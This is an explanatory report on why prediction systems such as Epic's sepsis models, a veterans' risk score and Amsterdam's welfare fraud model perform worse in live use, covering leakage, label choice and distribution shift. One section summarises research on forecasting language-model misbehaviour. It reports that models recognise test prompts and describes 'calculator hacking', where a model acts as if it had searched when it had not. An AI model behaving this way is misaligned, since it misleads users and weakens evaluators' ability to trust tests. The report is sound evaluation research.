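The choice of label can change a result even when the model and the patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from Epic's newer model, covering 198,494 hospital visits, with three standard definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The government's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and the definition for hospital quality reports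 gave 2,366 cases and 0.94. The paper also cites a test of the original model that used diagnosis codes as labels and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Clinical criteria have a weakness too, because patients can meet them late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases would have started antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before that point would count as early in a test, but it would come four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

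### Different patients

A later study compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022, which included the pandemic rise in sepsis alerts. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that in very sick people, sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems.

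Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. AUROC compares cases with non-cases, so it depends on who the non-cases are. Suppose half of a hospital's patients without sepsis have minor injuries, and a septic patient outranks them 99% of the time. The other half are seriously ill, and a septic patient outranks them 70% of the time. The hospital's AUROC is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.845

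A cancer centre that treats only the seriously ill would get 0.70 from the same model.

Dutta and colleagues' data show the same pattern. In 68% of the visits they studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital.

The variables useful for prediction also differ between wards. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference could be due to different numbers of patients. But only one variable, blood lactate, had a significant link in all nine hospital services.

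### Scores that follow the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score jumps at 10:15. At 10:50 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The jump counts as a prediction made 35 minutes early, but it gave the doctor no new information.

This order of events is common. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered cultures, antibiotics, fluids or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then measured the original model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

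| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 results from data leakage, which means that a test uses information nobody would have when the prediction is needed. Many of the scores behind that figure date from after the patient already had sepsis. The 0.62 still includes scores that rose because clinicians had begun to act. Without those, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would, and its PPV was no better than the base rate, so patients with an alert were no more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient. Part of this last drop may instead be due to the record containing less data so early in a stay.

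Blood cultures made the most difference of the individual orders. When the researchers counted only scores from before a culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's inputs probably encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments in Texas, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

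Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by deciding when the model will make its prediction and discarding every variable that staff record after that point. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to predict which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. The model excludes later scans, later blood tests and even the number of treatments, because a doctor planning the first treatment has none of this information. Leakage also occurs when records from the same patient appear in both the training and the test data, as with the jet engines in the previous section.

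### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, saying the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration and a low threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company told TechTarget that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. MedCity News (2021) adds that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning that should come before launch, and that a study in Colorado had found the model more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score.

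The threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more than 67% of cases. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for real alerts. In the Colorado comparison, the model did better than one older tool, but both could still be poor.

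The point about fine-tuning is stronger. If a model needs adjustment at each hospital, a test without that adjustment isn't fair. But this also means that a hospital could learn little from Epic's published AUROCs about how well the model would perform there on the day it was switched on.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression, takes its labels from Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital retrain it on local patients. By August 2025 it was in use at 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the locally tuned version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems:

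| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This is an improvement on the original model, which had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version's results also hardly change when the researchers count only scores from before clinicians acted, so most of the old leak is gone. Dutta and colleagues mostly agree. Under Sepsis-3, they found no drop in performance when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, though counting only those from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

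Some of the harder cases are missing from these figures. The new model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The Sepsis-3 label also requires cultures and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis are counted as not having it.

The thresholds also differ widely. Michigan misses 40% of cases at a threshold of 14, and it would miss more if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

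Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. They calculated its performance in two ways from the same 31,951 hospitalizations. The usual way gives each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, about as good as the tuned versions elsewhere, so local tuning may not be the main reason for the improvement.

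But nurses can't know which hours are the eight before onset until sepsis has begun. So Tuttle and colleagues also checked, for every hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this measure the average AUROC was 0.62, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to limit alert fatigue. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

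### How much performance usually falls

The original Epic model is an extreme case, but some loss of performance is normal. In 2022 Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng reviewed 86 deep learning systems for reading medical images. Of these, 81% performed worse on outside data. About half lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about a quarter lost at least 0.10.

Sepsis models perform very differently from one study to another, so a hospital that knows only the average could end up with either an excellent model or a poor one. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined 22 studies of models that predict sepsis more than four hours ahead and found an average AUROC of 0.926. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the result of another such study would probably fall, was 0.685 to 0.986. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* covered 235 models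 that predict death from sepsis. Few had been rigorously tested externally, and the externally validated models it pooled had an average AUROC of 0.794.

Calibration can fail even when a model still ranks patients well. The thyroid cancer model had an AUROC of 0.896 at the hospital that built it and 0.892 at a second hospital. But at the second hospital its probabilities predicted a total of about 29 cases of the resistant disease, and only 18 patients developed it. The probabilities were also much too extreme, with a calibration slope of only 0.304, though 18 cases are too few to estimate the slope precisely. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of systematic reviews, found that studies of early-warning models rarely check calibration.

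A model can also change between testing and use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the University of California, Los Angeles, that predicts death in hospital after surgery. The original model used 58 facts about each patient and had an AUROC of 0.925. The hospital's live data system could not supply all of them, so the working version used 32. The team dropped the procedure code, for example, which staff enter only after the operation.

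From May 2021 to December 2023 the working version had an AUROC of about 0.87. That is a modest loss, given that the original test included outpatients and the live one covered only inpatients at the larger and more acute hospital. The model also beat the standard rating that anaesthetists give patients before surgery, which had an AUROC of 0.81. Only 5.8% of flagged patients died, but that is still well above the overall death rate of about 1.6%. The test took place where the model was built, so it shows that the model still worked in live use there, but not whether it would work at another hospital.

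### Running silently beside normal work

A silent trial tests a system in live conditions without affecting care. The system receives real data as they arrive and stores its scores, but staff don't see the scores. The hospital later compares them with what happened to the patients. This catches faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the system three hours late. It also keeps the system's alerts from influencing the labels. Once clinicians see alerts, they may order more cultures for flagged patients, and under Sepsis-3 whether a patient counts as having sepsis depends partly on those orders.

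Dutta and colleagues ran the new Epic model silently for more than five months. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not do this because their hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts, so they tested the model after launch and checked that the rate of sepsis had not changed.

The trial has to be large enough to estimate the system's sensitivity precisely, because that estimate is used to choose a threshold. At a base rate of 3%, 1,000 patients include only about 30 with sepsis. If the system catches 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 42% to 78%, which is too wide. With 10,000 patients and 300 cases, the interval narrows to between 54% and 66%. A large health system sees that many patients in weeks, but a small rural hospital may need a year or more.

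Local validation is the same kind of check on the buying hospital's own patients, using live data or recent records. The hospital needs to choose a label that matches the purpose of the alerts, count only scores from before clinicians act, and report results separately for emergency, ward and intensive care patients. It can then set its own threshold and correct the probabilities. Retraining makes local validation more important, because two hospitals that each retrain the Epic model end up with slightly different models, and one can't simply rely on the other's results.

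### Simulating the launch of a language model

A language model has no single outcome to predict, so its developers have mostly tested it on prompts they wrote or selected to provoke failures. Such prompts show that a failure can happen, but not how often it will happen with ordinary users. Models can also recognise these prompts as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models, when asked which transcripts came from tests, picked out at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

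Their alternative, which they developed at OpenAI, uses past conversations:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation after a user's message and discard the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with fixed grading instructions. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
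5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Across the releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where they could compare the simulation with difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

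Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay as it had been under the previous model. The simulation beat the simpler forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Warnings matter most for kinds with changes that large, but nobody knows before launch which kinds those will be.

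To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The rates should have matched the real ones, and where they didn't, the difference came from the simulated software environment. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment is hardest to copy for coding agents, which edit files and call other programs, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the programs' responses, and gave it access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier responses. A model acting as judge took the imitation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

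Rare failures are harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. And old conversations can't show what users will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. Forecasts made from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own recent data. Even recent data age quickly. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that.

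## What happens when the world changes after launch?

When a hospital tests a prediction system on its own patients, it learns how well the system works for those patients at that time. After launch, the mix of patients, doctors' habits and the way laboratories record results all change, but the system still relies on patterns from older cases. How much harm this does, and how to fix it, depend on what has changed.

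### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X be the information about a case and Y the outcome. P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and there are two ways to break it into parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of case is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a given kind of case. P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X|Y) is what cases with a given outcome look like. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which part changes:

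| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of cases | The chance of the outcome for a given kind of case | Reweight the old cases, or collect more of the kinds that used to be rare |
| Label shift | The base rate | What cases with and without the outcome look like | Adjust the probabilities to the new base rate |
| Concept shift | The chance of the outcome for a given kind of case | The mix of cases, in the simplest version | Retrain on newly labelled cases |

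The kind of shift affects which performance figures change. In the invented embolism system from the first section, suppose the flag is all that anyone knows about a patient. Under covariate shift, the system might flag 500 of every 1,000 patients instead of 270. A flagged patient's chance of an embolism (the PPV) would still be 33%, but sensitivity would rise from 90% to 96%. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but PPV rises or falls with the base rate. Under concept shift, all of these figures can change, and no one can tell from the old data by how much.

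Covariate shift harms a prediction system only when cases for which it learned the wrong probabilities become more common. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which can slowly make a lending model that relies on income less accurate. As wages rise, more applicants have incomes that were rare in the training data. The bank could retrain the model with extra weight on the few past customers who had such incomes. But if prices have risen as fast as wages, a given income no longer indicates the same ability to repay, so the bank faces concept shift too.

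Label shift is a natural assumption in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. The base rate can also change when record-keeping changes. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes models that predicted which patients would have a poor result on a kidney test. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a new formula for the result, and the records listed the two formulas under different codes. A model trained on the old code could correctly predict a poor result and still be marked wrong because the result was recorded under the new code. Adjusting the probabilities would not have fixed this. After the researchers merged the codes into a single outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients.

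Ji and colleagues also found a clear concept shift. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying for certain consultations with hospital inpatients. In 2019 the share of all patients who had one fell from 0.52% to 0.35%, but among patients with congestive heart failure it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. These patients were as ill as before, but the payment rules had changed. A model that had learned to treat heart failure as a strong sign of a consultation was now wrong about these patients. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that any remedy for concept shift must include further learning, for instance from new labelled examples.

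The three kinds often occur together. Ji and colleagues found that 781 features of their insurance records changed in frequency between 2019 and the pandemic year of 2020. Office visits fell and remote appointments rose, which looks like covariate shift. But claims for diabetes also fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. Diabetes had probably not become rarer. Patients were seeing their doctors less often, so the absence of a recent diagnosis was weaker evidence than before that a patient didn't have the disease. The researchers tried using only the more stable features and filling in important missing ones, but neither worked.

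Hidden causes like these are common in tables of data about people. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) contrasts such tables with photographs, where people label the same image consistently and most shifts are changes in the images. A table usually omits some causes of the outcome, and when one of those changes, the relationship between the recorded facts and the outcome changes too.

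### The veterans' risk score

Each week, the US Veterans Health Administration uses a logistic regression model to estimate the chance that each of millions of primary care patients will die or go to hospital within 90 days. It converts these probabilities into ranks from 0 to 99, and several of its offices treat patients ranked 90 or higher as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined one version of the model, trained on 2016 data and launched in January 2019. The study applied the same formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans, with one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020, a total of 27.8 million observations.

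The model's performance did not change significantly from 2016 to 2018, but by 2020 its PPV had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. It produced an estimated 18,288 more false alarms than it would have at the 2016 rate.

The obvious reading is that the model had become worse at finding high-risk patients, but the paper's own tables point to a different cause. The model always flags the top 10%, however healthy or ill the veterans are. Sensitivity times the base rate is the share of all veterans whom it flags correctly, so

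PPV = sensitivity × base rate / 0.10

The yearly shares of hits, misses and false alarms that Kolla and colleagues report are enough to calculate each term. (Because of rounding, two of the PPVs below are 0.1 points lower than the published ones.)

| Scores from December | Base rate | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
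| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.2% |

Sensitivity hardly changed. If it had stayed at exactly 48.4% while the base rate fell to 2.97%, PPV would have been 14.4%, so the lower base rate accounts for about 3.8 points of the 4.0-point drop in PPV. The model flagged about the same share of the veterans who went on to die or enter hospital, but there were fewer of them, so healthier people filled more of the top 10%.

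The timing also casts doubt on the pandemic as the cause. Kolla and colleagues analysed 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020 separately and connect the decline with COVID-19, but the largest single-year fall, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between 2018 and 2019. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores run only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just beginning to disrupt American hospitals. Something else probably lowered the base rate first. Kolla and colleagues mention that better data, new diagnostic criteria and a different mix of patients can lower it, but they don't establish which of these did.

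To try to repair the model, the researchers identified 19 inputs whose distribution had changed markedly, such as office visits, hospital stays and some laboratory values. They then retrained it on the 2016 data without the inputs they suspected of causing the decline, but this did not reduce the fall in any of their measures. They also retrained it with all its inputs on data from 2018 and 2019, but the article's main text doesn't give the result.

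The formula shows that retraining could have achieved little. With a base rate of 2.97%, even a perfect model would have a PPV of only 29.7%, because there aren't enough true cases to fill the top 10%. To match the 2016 PPV, a new model would have to raise sensitivity from 48% to about 61%, much higher than the original ever reached.

Recalibration would give doctors more accurate probabilities, but the same people would still be in the top 10%. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, which was almost exactly right in 2016 but about a quarter too high in 2020. The agency could instead flag everyone above a fixed, corrected probability, and the number of flags would then fall along with the risk. That makes sense if the flag is meant to show that a patient is in danger. If it is used to fill a fixed number of places in a support programme, the top 10% may still be the right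 people to choose, and a lower PPV means only that the programme now reaches people at lower risk.

The difference matters for one of the agency's quality measures, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the flagged veterans who had a visit, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%, so an administrator comparing the two years would have been comparing different kinds of patients.

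### The spring of 2020

Other shifts take days. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model (see the previous section for its poor accuracy) in four health systems around the arrival of COVID-19. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
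|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the six weeks between the first two rows, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and most people who come in for those are fairly healthy. The cancellations can explain a higher share of patients with alerts, but not a higher number of alerts. If none of the missing patients had had an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to 14%, and the number would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those usually in hospital, or whom the model at least scored as sicker.

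The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Some must have been for patients in real danger. But even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses there said the number of alerts felt untenable. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

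The pandemic only slightly reduced the performance of some medical models. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, and found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826.

Electricity forecasters had the same problem as the hospitals. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports that forecasts of French demand were off by around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and that experts had to correct them by hand. This was a concept shift. Weekday demand had come to resemble a normal Saturday's, so a model that relied on the day of the week predicted the wrong pattern. But forecasters had a large advantage over the hospitals because they learn the true demand almost at once and can start correcting the model within days.

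### Predicting arrests in Chicago

Social change can produce a concept shift that takes years to show. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. Using facts such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty, they trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who reached those ages after a long fall in crime.

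To check calibration, the researchers fitted a straight line through zero to the actual arrests and the predicted probabilities. For the older group, the slope was close to 1, the value expected of a calibrated model. For the younger group, it was 0.53 with a short list of risk factors and 0.64 with a list of 35 features, so the models overpredicted arrest in that group by 89% and 56%. With the short list, a young person given a 40% chance of arrest had an actual chance of about 21%. The overprediction appeared within each of the three racial and ethnic groups examined, with slopes from 0.45 to 0.60.

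The ranking worsened less by the usual measure, AUROC, which fell from 0.726 to 0.669 with the short list and from 0.730 to 0.712 with the long one. But when the researchers trained new models on the younger group, on average only 53% of the people in the old models' highest-risk quarter were also in the new models' highest-risk quarter. If a programme had places for a quarter of these young people, replacing an old model with a new one would, on average, have given nearly half of the places to different people.

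Lowering every prediction to match the fall in arrests would not fully fix these models, because the relation between the risk factors and arrest had also changed. Retraining also involves a delay, because nobody can label a person as never arrested by the age of 24 until that person turns 25, and by then the next generation is already being scored. These were research models, so the errors had no direct consequences, but their AUROCs were at least as good as those of tools in use.

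*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the relative importance of each factor does not, so a new intercept is enough. In structural drift, the factors' weights are out of date and the developer has to re-estimate the model. It can be hard to tell which has happened by looking at individual factors. In the Polish intensive care registry that the paper analyses, 15 of 37 factors had a significantly different link with death in later years, even after adjustment for the others. Yet the model overall still ranked patients well and its calibration slope stayed near 1, although it predicted too many deaths. The changes in individual factors had partly cancelled each other out, leaving level drift.

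### How common is decline?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found that performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs, which is the figure people cite most often. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 launches at random dates. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it on data from a random later date, and divided its error on that date by its error at launch.

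The 91% is not an estimate for prediction systems in general. Fifteen of the datasets were flight delays at different US airports, eleven were the prices of different stocks, four were waiting times at clinics of one hospital and two were weather records from Basel. No dataset was about diagnosing or treating anyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about software that reads tissue samples, to which the 91% does not apply. However, Vela and colleagues chose only pairs of model and dataset that predicted well at the start, and only datasets without abrupt changes, so their models declined in conditions that would have looked safe to a user.

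Ji and colleagues got a much lower figure with a stricter question. They asked whether a model trained on last year's data did worse on this year's patients than a model trained on this year's data. They made 1,010 yearly comparisons across 242 outcomes, which were the most common diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results among 1.6 million insured patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The old model's AUROC was significantly lower, by more than 0.01, in 98 comparisons (9.7%). Of these, 62 were in 2020, about a quarter of that year's comparisons, compared with about 5% in earlier years. Nearly all the earlier cases were laboratory results, and some were due to changes in how they were recorded.

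The more common method, comparing a model with its own past performance, gives different results. It flagged 72 of the comparisons, but in 35 of those retraining would not have produced a better model. It also missed 61 cases where the old model was out of date. For instance, the model that predicted colonoscopies had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a new model did better still.

In the same study, at least one group of patients was worse off with the old model in 93.0% of the comparisons. The researchers used a program to search for the group where the old model did worst, and the program could use patients' outcomes to define that group. One example they give is people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, a group a hospital can't identify in advance. The result shows that an average can hide local failures, but it gives little information about how many patients those failures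 affect.

Several studies of hospital data found little or no decline in how well models ranked patients by risk. In Hong Kong, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients from 2018. A model trained on ten-year-old data, from 2008, had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed six models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals. They found no significant change in AUROC from 2018 or 2019 to 2021, and no surge of alerts during the pandemic.

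Most of the researchers in the German study worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models, and they left out earlier years in which they suspected that hospitals had under-recorded delirium and sepsis. Excluding those years is sensible when building a model, but it also removes a shift that a live system would have had to handle. Their tables show a problem that AUROC doesn't reveal. At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both of those years and lower in between. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have fallen from 14% to less than 10%. Alerts began increasing before the pandemic, probably because staff were recording more about each patient.

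Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found both patterns. They used six sources of medical data with a date on every record, which are scarce because hospitals often remove dates to protect privacy. Models for intensive care, chest x-rays and liver transplants stayed fairly stable, although the intensive care and x-ray data gave dates only to within three years, which could have smoothed out sudden drops. Models that predicted cancer survival were less stable. Their AUROC jumped in 1988, when US cancer registries introduced a detailed set of codes for the extent of the disease. When the registries dropped the codes in 2003, many models that relied on them failed abruptly.

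The lung cancer models trained on all the earlier years avoided that drop, unlike those trained on only the latest four, because they had also learned to predict without the codes. This is a reason to keep old data when retraining. But in national COVID-19 records, where the disease and its treatment changed from month to month, models trained on recent data did better. Simpler models tended to stay accurate longer. For lung cancer, a neural network initially outperformed a logistic regression but fell behind it after four years.

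A model's probabilities seem to go wrong more often than its rankings. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models from 2014 to 2023. They predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and all three lost both accuracy and calibration. An automatic procedure corrected each model two to six times. The corrections kept the probabilities for death and pneumonia close to the observed frequencies, but restored accuracy only for the readmission model.

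Nearly all of these results come from running models on old records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most research on performance over time uses registries or research datasets instead of live systems, where data can also arrive late or in a new format. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four live systems at one large healthcare organisation and found that calibration drifted in all of them. But the study excluded any system that staff had retrained or given a new threshold, so it describes what happens to systems that nobody maintains.

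## What goes wrong when a system is used on people or for purposes it was not built for?

A prediction system can fail from its first day of use if its developer trained it on data from people unlike those it will score, or trained it to predict something other than what its users want to know. Either mistake is easy to miss because the scores still look normal.

Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on welfare cases that its staff had already chosen to investigate, then used it on everyone who applied. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that outsiders have seldom evaluated public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on the city's records.

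### Smart Check from design to pilot

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, an AI system, to replace the caseworker's initial screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding wrongdoing, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

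Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each fact raises or lowers the score and adds up these amounts, so staff can see where a score came from. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

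The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before launching a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

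To correct the model's bias by nationality, the team changed how much each training case counted. Suppose two groups are equally large, and staff flagged 60% of one and 47% of the other as worth investigating. The team could give flagged cases a weight of 0.89 in the first group and 1.14 in the second, and the remaining cases 1.16 and 0.88. Flagged cases would then make up about 53.5% of the weighted total in each group, so facts that only distinguish the groups would be less useful for predicting which cases were flagged. Amsterdam's reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

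The city was now confident enough to list the model in a public catalogue of government algorithms. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, states that the model could judge applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. A live pilot followed in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

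Investigations went up instead of down, and the model's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot that November. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

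### What a score of 0.56 meant

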